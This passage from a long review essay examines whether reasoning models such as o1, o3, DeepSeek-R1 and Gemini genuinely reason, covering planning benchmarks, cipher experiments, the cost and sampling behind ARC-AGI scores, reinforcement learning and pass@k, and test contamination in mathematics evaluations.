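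o1-preview also often failed to identify problems that had no solution. The group took 100 of the small problems and added a condition that made each goal impossible, such as requiring block c to be on block d and d to be on c at once. o1-preview correctly labelled 27% as unsolvable. For 54% it gave a full plan, and for the other 19% it returned an empty plan without explanation. It sometimes justified a wrong answer by reinterpreting the rules. In one case it counted block a as being on c because a was on b and b was on c.

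Earlier models had generally identified none of the impossible problems, so o1-preview's 27% was progress. But it now also misclassified some solvable problems as impossible, including 11.5% of those with random names.

The group's last complaint was about cost and guarantees. o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 problems, against $0.65 for GPT-4o, and the experiments cost almost $1,900 in under a week. Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. The comparison is a strong reason to use Fast Downward for stacking blocks, but it has little bearing on whether o1 can plan.

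The paper concludes that o1's gains were neither general nor robust, which was a fair description of the model in September 2024. The group had criticized earlier models much more harshly, taking their scores on disguised problems as a sign that those models retrieve rather than reason.

### Harder problems and an outside checker

A month later, the group extended the experiment in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) and found the same pattern in Logistics, a set of delivery problems. o1-preview solved 94% of 200 plain problems and 52% of newly disguised ones. It did much worse on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a grid and can get them permanently stuck, solving 12.7% of 55 problems. Llama 3.1 405B, the best earlier model on Blocksworld, had solved none.

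Results on scheduling varied just as widely. The smaller o1-mini solved 96% of graph-colouring problems, in which connected points must have different colours, compared with 16% for GPT-4. On a travel-planning benchmark, o1-preview scored only 10%, up from a previous best of 4.4%.

*On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (2024), another early evaluation, also had mixed results. It reports that o1-preview followed constraints more accurately but struggled with complicated spatial tasks and with actions that had little connection to ordinary language.

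The most informative part of the October paper concerns an outside checker. Before o1, Kambhampati had recommended pairing a language model with a program that tests each proposed answer and reports what is wrong with it, after which the model tries again. His group now did this with o1-preview, allowing up to ten rounds:

| Problems | o1-preview alone | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 20 or more steps | 23.6% | 98.2% |
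| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64% | 94% |
| Travel itineraries | 10% | 65% |
| Sokoban | 12.7% | 43.6% |
| Trips to 10 cities | 4% | 15.5% |

These results support Kambhampati's view that models need a reliable checker. They also count against a stronger version of it, that the model contributes little more than guesses. The checker doesn't write plans, so to reach 98.2% on long Blocksworld problems within seven rounds, o1-preview had to produce a fully correct plan of at least 20 steps for nearly all of them. Its main weakness on these problems was therefore that it often failed to detect its own mistakes. The group could not tell how o1 used the checker's feedback, because OpenAI hid the intermediate text.

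### Ciphers and improbable sentences

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that the way to understand a language model is to ask what its training rewarded. A model trained to predict the next word of internet text should be better at producing common text than rare text, even in tasks where the right answer doesn't depend on how common the text is. "Autoregression" is the technical name for this next-word prediction, and the "embers" are its lingering effects.

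The Caesar cipher, which Chollet later used as an example, shows what they meant. With a shift of 13, "Well" becomes "Jryy", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "Iqxx". Anyone who follows the procedure can decode both equally easily. But a shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common online, because internet users adopted it long ago to hide spoilers and punchlines.

GPT-4 correctly decoded a message in which each letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is a fluent English sentence with the same number of words, which is roughly what one would expect from a system that can produce plausible sentences but fails to decode the individual letters.

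The researchers separated the effects of task frequency and output probability. Task frequency is how common a particular version of a task is. For example, ciphers that shift letters by 13 are more common than those that shift them by 12. Output probability is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text. In the cipher task, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was an improbable one.

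In October 2024 McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, ran several of the tasks again on o1-preview. (Yao had joined OpenAI by then. The paper discloses this and adds that he took no part in its speculation about how o1 works.)

Output probability still affected accuracy. On the ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. o1-preview eliminated more than four-fifths of GPT-4's errors on probable sentences but only about two-fifths of those on improbable ones. The same tendency appeared when the model reversed lists of words, decoded Pig Latin or swapped articles with the words before them.

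The effect of task frequency shrank a great deal. o1-preview scored about the same on common and rare versions of five tasks. For example, it scored 100% at making acronyms from the first letter of each word, which is common, and 99.9% at making them from the second letter, which is rare.

Scores that close to perfect can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1-preview sorted the list substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded less probable sentences more accurately with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. Even where accuracy was equal, it used many more hidden reasoning tokens on the rare cipher and the rare acronym than on the common ones.

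Chollet had said in June 2024 that language models could handle only the common shifts in a Caesar cipher. o1-preview often handled rare shifts correctly too, but it did not perform as well as a solver that had fully mastered the procedure. Rare shifts required more computation, and the model made more mistakes on them when the sentence was hard to predict.

McCoy and colleagues concluded that training for reasoning can reduce a model's sensitivity to probability but might not remove it. They could keep their old position more easily than Kambhampati could, because it had always been a matter of degree. They had claimed only that models would do worse on a rare cipher, not that models could not decode it. The weakness of such a claim is that almost any remaining gap confirms it. Nobody had said in 2023 how large the gap should be after a different kind of training, so the re-test could show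 that a gap remained, but not whether it was shrinking faster or slower than their theory implied.

### The "large reasoning model"

The two groups also classified o1 differently. McCoy's group put it on the same charts as earlier models and called it a language model optimised for reasoning. Kambhampati's group called it a "large reasoning model" (LRM), "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs". Because the group put o1 in a separate category, it could publish o1's scores in a paper whose title began "LLMs Still Can't Plan".

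The group had decent reasons for the new name at the time. OpenAI had presented o1 as a new series and restarted its numbering at 1. It had also kept the design secret, so the group could only guess how the system worked. The group suspected that OpenAI had built something like AlphaGo around a modified GPT-4o. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, looks ahead by trying out sequences of moves and evaluating where they lead. If the guess was right, o1's moves would be pieces of a chain of thought, and the system would try out several continuations before choosing one. The language model would then arguably be only one component of the system.

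The new name also fitted Kambhampati's March 2024 argument that nothing in "the training and use of LLMs" suggested that they could do principled reasoning. Because o1 was trained differently, that argument did not automatically apply to it.

*DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, describes how an ordinary language model learned, through reinforcement learning, to check its work, reconsider and try other approaches within a single continuous response. The paper contrasts this with Monte Carlo tree search, the look-ahead method that AlphaGo made famous. The model still answers questions by predicting one token after another.

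This shows that a system can behave much like o1 without a search program around the language model, though it does not reveal what OpenAI did with o1. The group's guess about extra reinforcement learning holds up well, but its guess about trying out continuations turned out to be unnecessary.

Chollet's account of o3, in which a second model judged many chains of thought, has the same problem. He may have been right about the behaviour, since trying an approach and backing out of it is a kind of search. But DeepSeek's result showed that this search doesn't need separate machinery, because one network can write down an approach, find fault with it and start on another in the same text. o3 did produce several samples per puzzle in the ARC tests, so some process must have chosen among finished attempts, but that is much simpler than the guided search Chollet described. His case for seeing o3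 as partly outside the language-model paradigm is therefore weaker.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) treats reasoning models as a new generation of language models that differ from earlier ones mainly in their training. By 2026 Kambhampati's own group wrote in similar terms. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Kambhampati and colleagues call DeepSeek-R1 and its relatives "transformer-based large language models" that have undergone further training. A transformer is the standard type of network behind language models, so on this description the architecture had not changed.

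If that is right, "LLMs can't plan" was too broad. The narrower claim that models trained only to predict text and then to please human raters do not plan reliably is still useful, and the evidence for it has held up well. But we can infer much less about future models from it than from the original slogan, because developers could and did change how they trained language models.

### Planning results up to 2026

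Researchers have since tested newer models on far harder problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), later extended to cover newer models, compares language models with the planning programs that won the International Planning Competition in 2023. The researchers generated 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban. The new problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most 5 in PlanBench's standard problems, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps.

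Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools. A separate program checked the plans, but only to mark them, so it gave the models no help. The three planning programs had 30 minutes per problem. As in Mystery Blocksworld, the researchers ran everything a second time with random strings for names:

| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
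| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planning program) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the ordinary problems, more than any of the planning programs, and only 14 fewer when the names were disguised. Kambhampati had relied on the collapse of GPT-4's scores on disguised problems as evidence of retrieval, but Gemini, the best model in this test, showed almost no such collapse.

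GPT-4.1's results support the narrower version of his claim. OpenAI released the model in April 2025, long after o1, but didn't give it comparable training for reasoning. It solved 20 ordinary problems and none of the disguised ones. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's specific training for reasoning probably explains its much higher score.

Gemini's intermediate text shows that, despite the random names, it often recognised a familiar domain from its structure, for instance by working out that a grid with things to push must be Sokoban. It did this consistently in four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, and never in the other four. With random names, it lost seven problems in each group, which is 7% of its total in the recognised domains and 5% in the others. If recognition had protected its score by letting it use methods seen in training, it should have lost far more problems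 in the domains it did not recognise.

The model may still have been using a familiar method in Blocksworld. It often moved every block to the table and then built the goal from scratch, a well-known strategy that always works and takes little ingenuity. This counts as reasoning by Chollet's first definition, but perhaps not by his second, which requires building a new procedure. Compared with the planning programs, Gemini did best in domains where the same few actions repeat. In Rovers, which involves coordinating several planetary vehicles, it solved 16 of 45 problems, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

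Corrêa and colleagues caution that they accepted any plan that worked, and that conventional programs are still much better at finding the shortest one. They add that the models use far more computing power than a planning program running on a single processor core.

Some later evidence is less favourable to the models. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, 2026) divides planning into eight kinds of question, such as which actions are possible in a given state, whether a state can ever be reached, and what would follow from an action. It reports that, with a few exceptions, every model tested scored below 65%, and that the models could not even reliably identify which actions were available.

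A model can write a valid plan of several hundred steps and still fail to list all the available actions, possibly because the two tasks demand different things. A planner needs to find only one useful action at each step, while the list is wrong if it omits any action. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), which uses the same benchmark's 1,040 questions, also argues that planning in language models is not one ability, and claims evidence for two. If so, a model that scores well on finding plans may still be weak at reasoning about them.

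Kambhampati has partly changed his view. He and his colleagues open the 2026 position paper by crediting models such as DeepSeek-R1 with leading "recent advances in general planning and problem solving", which he would have been unlikely to write two years earlier. He had long insisted on pairing a model with a program that checks its answers. He and his colleagues now argue that when developers train a model on answers that a program has verified, they are "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters", so the checking has already been done during training.

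This is a reasonable account of the training, and it explains why the new models succeed where the old ones failed. But it revises his 2024 position that language models could not plan by themselves, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had no checker while it was planning. His disagreement with other researchers is now about the text that models write before they answer, which he thinks people wrongly treat as a record of reasoning. His talk at an ICML workshop on planning in July 2026 was titled *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models*.

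## The argument that sampling and cost explain the scores

Some critics accepted o3's ARC-AGI-1 score but disputed the explanation for it. They argued that a system may be searching rather than reasoning if it trains on hundreds of similar puzzles and then makes a thousand attempts at each test puzzle, at a cost of thousands of dollars. The objection deserves an answer because its factual premises are roughly right.

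Different people supplied different parts of this argument. In *o3, AGI, the art of the demo*, published the day after OpenAI's demonstration, Marcus (2024) called o3 "insanely expensive" and repeated an estimate that its best run cost about 1,000 times as much as paying Mechanical Turk workers. He worried more that o3 might work only on predictable kinds of problem, for which a company can generate large amounts of practice material in advance. He did not object to repeated attempts in themselves. In a follow-up post, *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, he focused on OpenAI's use of ARC puzzles in training.

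The philosopher Toby Ord objected to how much text o3 generated. He calculated that in the larger run it made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and wrote about 137 pages per attempt, or some 43 million words per puzzle, almost as many as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. His ten-year-old could solve such a puzzle in about four minutes. Ord granted that o3 had achieved something, but wrote that this was "not how intelligence solves the puzzle".

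### What extra attempts can do

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a particular puzzle each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts is right is then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of six attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. With 1,024 attempts, at least one right answer is practically certain.

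A right answer among the attempts counts only if the system submits it, and o3 had no access to the answer key. To choose an answer, a program can run computer code against test cases, or a second model can score each attempt. The simplest method is majority voting, in which the system submits the most common answer.

Voting can select the right answer even when most attempts are wrong. Suppose a model produces the right grid in 5% of its attempts, and its mistakes vary so much that no single wrong grid appears in more than 1%. In 1,024 attempts, the right grid appears about 51 times and the most common wrong grid perhaps 20 times, so the vote nearly always selects the right one.

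Now suppose that a tempting misreading of the rule leads to the same wrong grid in 8% of attempts. That grid gets about 82 votes against 51 for the right one and usually wins. More attempts make the wrong grid even more likely to win, because voting selects the answer the model produces most often.

Voting also needs many attempts to help a weak model. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, six attempts will include two or more right answers only about 3% of the time, so the right answer will rarely win the vote.

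Repeated attempts help only if the model already has some tendency to produce the right answer. This differs from blind guessing, which would almost never work. Even a 4-by-4 grid with ten colours has 10¹⁶ possible contents, so a set of 1,024 random grids would include the right one about once in ten trillion sets.

### How much six attempts can explain

The larger o3 run used about 172 times as much computation as the smaller one and scored 11.8 points higher on the semi-private puzzles. That is a small gain for so much more computation, although it did cut failures by almost half. The token counts that ARC Prize published work out to about 56,000 per attempt in both runs, so the extra computation went into making more attempts rather than longer ones.

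Most of the score was already there with six attempts, and the formula shows how little six attempts can do for a weak model. If GPT-4o, which had scored 5%, made six attempts at every puzzle and an infallible judge always picked out a right answer when there was one, it would score at most about 26%. The same calculation run backwards gives a minimum for o3. To reach its six-attempt score of 75.7% with an infallible judge, it had to be right in at least 21% of its individual attempts. (Both limits still hold if some puzzles are much easier than others, because extra attempts help most when the chance of success is spread evenly.)

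OpenAI did not say how o3 chose among its attempts. Any real selection method sometimes misses a correct answer, so the true success rate per attempt was probably well above 21%. Sampling may explain the last 12 points of o3's score, but it cannot explain most of the jump from GPT-4o.

Ord's complaint about volume still partly holds after this calculation. Even in the smaller run, o3 wrote about 335,000 tokens per puzzle, or roughly a quarter of a million words. ARC Prize put the cost at $26 or $27 a puzzle, compared with the roughly $5 it had paid people. People do not solve coloured-grid puzzles this way. But a process can be wasteful and still count as reasoning, and Chollet had praised o3 for the same search that Ord found so unlike intelligence.

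### Practice on the puzzle format

OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. The contest's rules allowed this, as Marcus accepted, but he complained that viewers of the demonstration could easily think o3 had seen only the examples in each puzzle, as a person would have. He also thought that OpenAI's and Chollet's graphs exaggerated the breakthrough by leaving out competing work, including a result from Jacob Andreas's laboratory at MIT that was about halfway between those of o1 and o3.

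Marcus asked for a test of the same model without the ARC practice, and by his account Chollet publicly agreed that this would have been the best thing to show. ARC Prize said in its announcement that it had not yet tested such a model.

The closest substitute came in April 2025, when OpenAI released a different model under the name o3. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI said it had not directly trained this version on ARC, although some indirect exposure was likely because the puzzles are public. On the semi-private set, the model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. The medium score counts seven puzzles as wrong because the model returned no result for them.

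At the high setting, the model often timed out and answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize warned against using that figure because the puzzles it answered first tended to be easier.

Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, said the episode reminded him of Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company. He had a fair point about the product, since customers could not get the performance OpenAI had advertised four months earlier. He also noted that Andreas's group had reported 61%, which was higher than the released o3's score if the two measures were comparable.

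But the comparison to fraud goes too far. ARC Prize had tested the preview itself, so the December score did not depend on OpenAI's own claims. The released model differed from the preview in more than its training on ARC. OpenAI had tuned it for chat and enabled it to read images, and did not offer customers as much computation as the preview had used. A lower score from this model does not show that the earlier score was false.

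The released model's score is more useful as a test of Marcus's argument about practice. If familiarity with the format had produced most of the preview's 75.7%, a model without direct practice should have fallen back towards GPT-4o's 5%, but the released model scored 53%. Practice, tuning for chat and the smaller amount of computation may each account for part of the 23-point difference, but the published results don't show how much each contributed.

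Jack Cole's earlier contest entry is also evidence against practice as the main explanation for the scores. Chollet thought that the entry would have scored only 1 or 2% if it had relied solely on its practice with millions of puzzles.

### Whether training adds abilities

A subtler version of the sampling argument is about training. Reinforcement learning might only make a model more likely to solve on its first attempt the problems it could already solve given enough attempts, rather than teach it to solve problems that were beyond it.

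Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart by testing which problems models could solve at all, given many attempts. They compared open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right, without requiring a system to pick out the right one.

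To estimate pass@k, they generated n answers, counted the c correct ones, and calculated how often a random selection of k would include at least one of those:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. For example, if only one of 20 answers is right, 30% of selections of six contain it.

The results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, show the pattern:

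| Stage of training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training almost tripled the model's accuracy on a single attempt, but reduced the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, all of them among the 23 that the original model solved. The researchers also found that the original model assigned a high probability to the trained model's answers. They concluded that the trained model's abilities came from the original model and did not extend beyond it.

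This conclusion is awkward for both sides because it implies that reinforcement learning contributed less than OpenAI and DeepSeek had claimed, and that models trained mainly to predict text were more capable than critics had suggested when they described them as mere retrievers before o1. If such a model can write a valid solution to an olympiad problem once in 200 attempts, its weakness is at least partly unreliability.

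Some of those successes could be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check, Yue and colleagues read the working for some of the hardest questions. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 rarely solved problems it got right. On the AIME, it had one for five of six, leaving out one unclear case. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

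In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) went beyond spot checks and counted an attempt only if both the answer and the working were correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than its original version on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the competition took place after the original model's training data ended.

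Their reply has its own weakness because another language model, with only 8 billion parameters, judged the working. They had it check each solution several times and confirmed some of its verdicts by hand, but the trained model's tidier style could still have biased those verdicts. The advantage also disappeared on Minerva, a benchmark with many physics questions, possibly because the training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

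### Why training can miss rare solutions

Later work explains much of the disagreement, and part of the explanation follows from DeepSeek's published reward formula. If all 16 attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the group's mean, so training favours none of them. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in about 85% of groups. Yet the model would still solve it within 256 attempts about 92% of the time. A score based on 256 attempts therefore reflects abilities that training can rarely reinforce.

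Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traced the losses to these rarely solved problems. Ordinary training made the rare solutions rarer. A modified method that kept the model close to its original behaviour on such problems preserved more of the rare solutions and also improved accuracy on single attempts. So the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found is a real effect of common training methods, but it is not inevitable.

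In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to add abilities to models. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning changed the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of −0.5 percentage points, much as Yue and colleagues would have expected. The researchers then selected 20 problems per round near each model's limit, showed the model worked solutions from a stronger teacher, and resumed reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share was 9.8 points higher than in the original models. Some of the new methods came from the teacher, however, and Yue and colleagues had also found that learning from a stronger model's solutions could extend the range of problems a model can solve.

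In other experiments, reinforcement learning helped without a teacher. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a model trained this way to write formal specifications of what a program should do. It solved 96.3% of the test problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% for the same model before reinforcement learning. It solved 33 problems that the earlier version did not, and failed on one that the earlier version solved.

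*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports a similar gain on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. After training, the models could handle more numbers, as well as arrangements of operations that the training had not included.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these findings. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve in 128 attempts only if the original training had not already covered the task heavily and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. The original training does cover school and competition mathematics heavily, which may be why Yue and colleagues saw so little expansion there.

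Reinforcement learning seems to have limits even under good conditions. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that a model that had seen two-part problems learned through reinforcement to solve problems with three to five parts, but a model that knew the separate skills and had never seen them combined did not improve. *OMEGA* (2025) reports large gains on individual mathematical skills, but accuracy near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

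Other research supports Yue and colleagues without using reinforcement learning at all. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a way to sample from a model that has not had this training, favouring responses with a high overall probability under the model. Its single answers were about as accurate as those of a model trained with reinforcement learning. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, questioned whether favouring likely responses explained the improvement, because generating several answers and grading them well produced most of the same gain. Under either explanation, the model could already do more without reinforcement learning than its usual first answer suggested.

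Reinforcement learning thus often makes existing abilities more reliable and sometimes extends them, especially by combining skills in longer chains. There are few clear cases of it producing a wholly new strategy. The implications for o3 are less clear, because these experiments mostly used small open models and short training runs, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much training o3 received. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would eventually take a model beyond the abilities it started with.

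### What happened to the price

High scores on ARC-AGI-1 have become much cheaper, which suggests that they did not depend on a thousand expensive attempts. In 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the test for about $0.52 a puzzle. ARC Prize verified the result, and Zvi Mowshowitz reported it in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. ARC Prize's current estimate for the larger o3 run is $4,560 a puzzle. By these figures, the price fell by a factor of almost 9,000 while the score rose by about 10 points. Even o3's six-attempt run cost about 50 times as much per puzzle as Gemini's.

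The o3 figure is only an estimate, because OpenAI never sold the preview. ARC Prize has changed it twice and now uses the price of a later product, o3-pro, at $80 per million tokens. Ord's figure of about $30,000 a puzzle probably comes from an earlier version of the estimate. One row of ARC Prize's table still implies a price of about $600 per million tokens, which would put the larger run at around $34,000 a puzzle. The fall in price is enormous on any of these figures, but it measures what customers pay, not how much computation the models do.

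Marcus wrote in December 2024 that o3 would not match science graduates even if it became a thousand times cheaper. ARC Prize expected the cost to fall dramatically within months or years, and its forecast was much more accurate. Gemini costs $0.52 a puzzle, about a tenth of what ARC Prize paid people.

The cheap result shows that these puzzles can be solved without a very expensive search. Repeated attempts are also a poor explanation for Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, where it took fewer actions than the human baseline on most levels.

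The low price does little to answer the objection about practice. Google had more than a year after o3 in which it could have trained on ARC's public puzzles or on new ones like them. If training had turned a solution that a model finds once in a hundred attempts into its usual first answer, the price would also be low. This would not show that Gemini can't reason, since people also get faster with practice, but it would make the 98% score weaker evidence that the model can handle an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

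## The argument that models had seen the problems, from school sums to olympiads

Gemini scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, but the score didn't show how much practice on similar puzzles had helped it. In mathematics, critics suspected that the models had already seen the test questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. It can happen without anyone cheating, because people post competition problems and solutions on public forums, and developers train models on text gathered from the internet.

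A short formula shows how contamination raises a score. Let c be the share of the test that was in the training data, r the model's accuracy on those problems and s its accuracy on the rest:

score = c × r + (1 − c) × s

A model that solves 40% of problems it has never seen would score 56.5% on a test if it had seen 30% of the questions and got 95% of those right. Critics are asking about the 40%, but outsiders see only the 56.5%, because companies rarely disclose enough about their training data to work out how much of the test a model has seen.

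Researchers can test whether a model is remembering answers in three ways. They can alter known problems so that a memorised answer is wrong. They can use problems published after the model's training ended, which it can't have seen, though it may have seen similar ones. Or they can use problems that nobody has solved, so that there is no complete solution to remember. Even a model that passes the last test may have read about every technique it used. So as the tests get stricter, the claim that a model had seen the problems tends to become the weaker claim that it had seen the methods.

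### Changing the names and numbers

In October 2024, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 test questions from GSM8K, the set of school word problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template in 50 ways. They gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models, including o1-preview.

Most models scored lower on the new versions, typically by 1 to 9 percentage points, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was high compared with the scores on the rewritten ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation, which fits some of the smaller models, such as Google's Gemma 2 9B, better than it fits GPT-4o. GPT-4o's drop was negligible, so by this test it did not owe much of its score to memorised answers.

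Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) that chance alone would produce the spread of scores that Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign of fragile reasoning. Across the 50 sets of questions, the best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and by around 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. For any solver that gets about 80% of questions right, the standard deviation on sets of 100 is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such sets typically differ by about 18 points.

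The result for 21 of 25 models looks harder to dismiss, since 25 coin tosses give at least 21 heads only about once in 2,200 tries. But the models' results were not independent, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If the original numbers happened to be slightly easier, every model would have benefited. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing numbers close to the original ranges.

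Chance cannot explain the results of their most striking experiment, in which they added a clause to each question that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

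Accuracy on these questions fell by more than 65 points for Phi-3-mini, the worst affected model, and by about 17 points for o1-preview. Several models hardly improved when they were first shown eight worked versions of the same question without the distracting clause.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching rather than true logical reasoning". In the abstract they went further and hypothesised that current models could not reason logically at all. (Several of them later wrote Apple's more famous puzzle paper, which is about the process behind models' answers.)

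The kiwi experiment is weak evidence of contamination. A model that had memorised the original question would give the original answer, but o1-mini did a new calculation that included an irrelevant number. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest, more plausibly, that the training examples contained only information needed for the solution, so the models learned to use every number. Schoolchildren learn something similar from textbooks, and a comparison with them would have helped to show how far this mistake distinguishes models from people. The experiment does show that o1-preview, a month after its release, was still easy to mislead on sums it could otherwise do.

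### New problems and full proofs

The six problems in the USA Mathematical Olympiad of March 2025 were not in any model's training data. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested leading reasoning models on the problems within hours of their release. Each problem requires a proof, so a model cannot succeed by guessing a number. In one, contestants must show that for any positive integers k and d, every digit of nᵏ in base 2n exceeds d once the odd number n is large enough.

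Every model tried every problem four times. Two of four expert judges, all with olympiad experience, independently marked each solution out of seven, so a perfect paper earned 42 points. The first models they graded all scored under 5%. They added others later, which the judges could not mark fully blind:

| Model | When graded | Points out of 42 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January version) | First round | 2.0 | 4.8% |
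| o1-pro | First round | 1.2 | 2.9% |
| o3-mini | First round | 0.9 | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Added later | 10.3 | 24.5% |
| o3 | Added later | 9.1 | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | Added later | 12.6 | 30.0% |

Critics were quick to cite the first results. In April 2025 Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, discussed them in an essay called *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*. The title was fair given the evidence at the time, because companies had been advertising near-perfect scores on the AIME while the same kind of model could prove almost nothing on a harder exam it had never seen.

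But unlike the AIME problems, the olympiad problems were new and required proofs rather than just numbers. The need for proofs probably mattered more. A training method like DeepSeek's, which ignores the working, does little to teach a model what a complete proof looks like. Petrov and colleagues found signs of this. Alibaba's QwQ correctly deduced that all even numbers satisfied the conditions of one problem, but put only the number 2 in the box where it had been trained to put its answer. Other models found a pattern in small cases and asserted without proof that it always held.

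The models' answers also almost always presented the problem as solved, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed. This was arguably a worse sign than the low scores, because a user who cannot check a proof has no way to tell a correct one from a flawed one presented as correct.

Gemini 2.5 Pro soon scored about 25%, five times the best score in the first round, although most of its points came from the two easiest problems and it scored nothing on three of the others. Petrov and colleagues list it as available before the problems became public, so it could not have trained on the solutions. Within weeks, the first results were out of date as a measure of what reasoning models could do with new problems.

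### The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

Four months later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported scoring 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with full marks on five problems and no points on the sixth. The contest's problems are new each year, so neither system could have memorised the solutions.

The olympiad's coordinators, who mark the students' papers, certified only Google DeepMind's score. OpenAI recruited three former olympiad medallists to mark its proofs, and they had to agree on each mark. The difference matters because OpenAI's score of 35 was the lowest that earned gold that year, and one lost point would have meant silver. OpenAI published its proofs, so others could check them.

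Both systems wrote in ordinary mathematical prose. OpenAI's model worked without internet access, code or other tools and had about as much time as the students, according to a summary posted in the Lean community (2025), an online forum for users of a proof-checking language. Nobody outside the company knew how much computation the model used in that time. Google DeepMind also kept to the time limit, but Luong and Lockhart disclosed that it had given Gemini a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints about olympiad questions.

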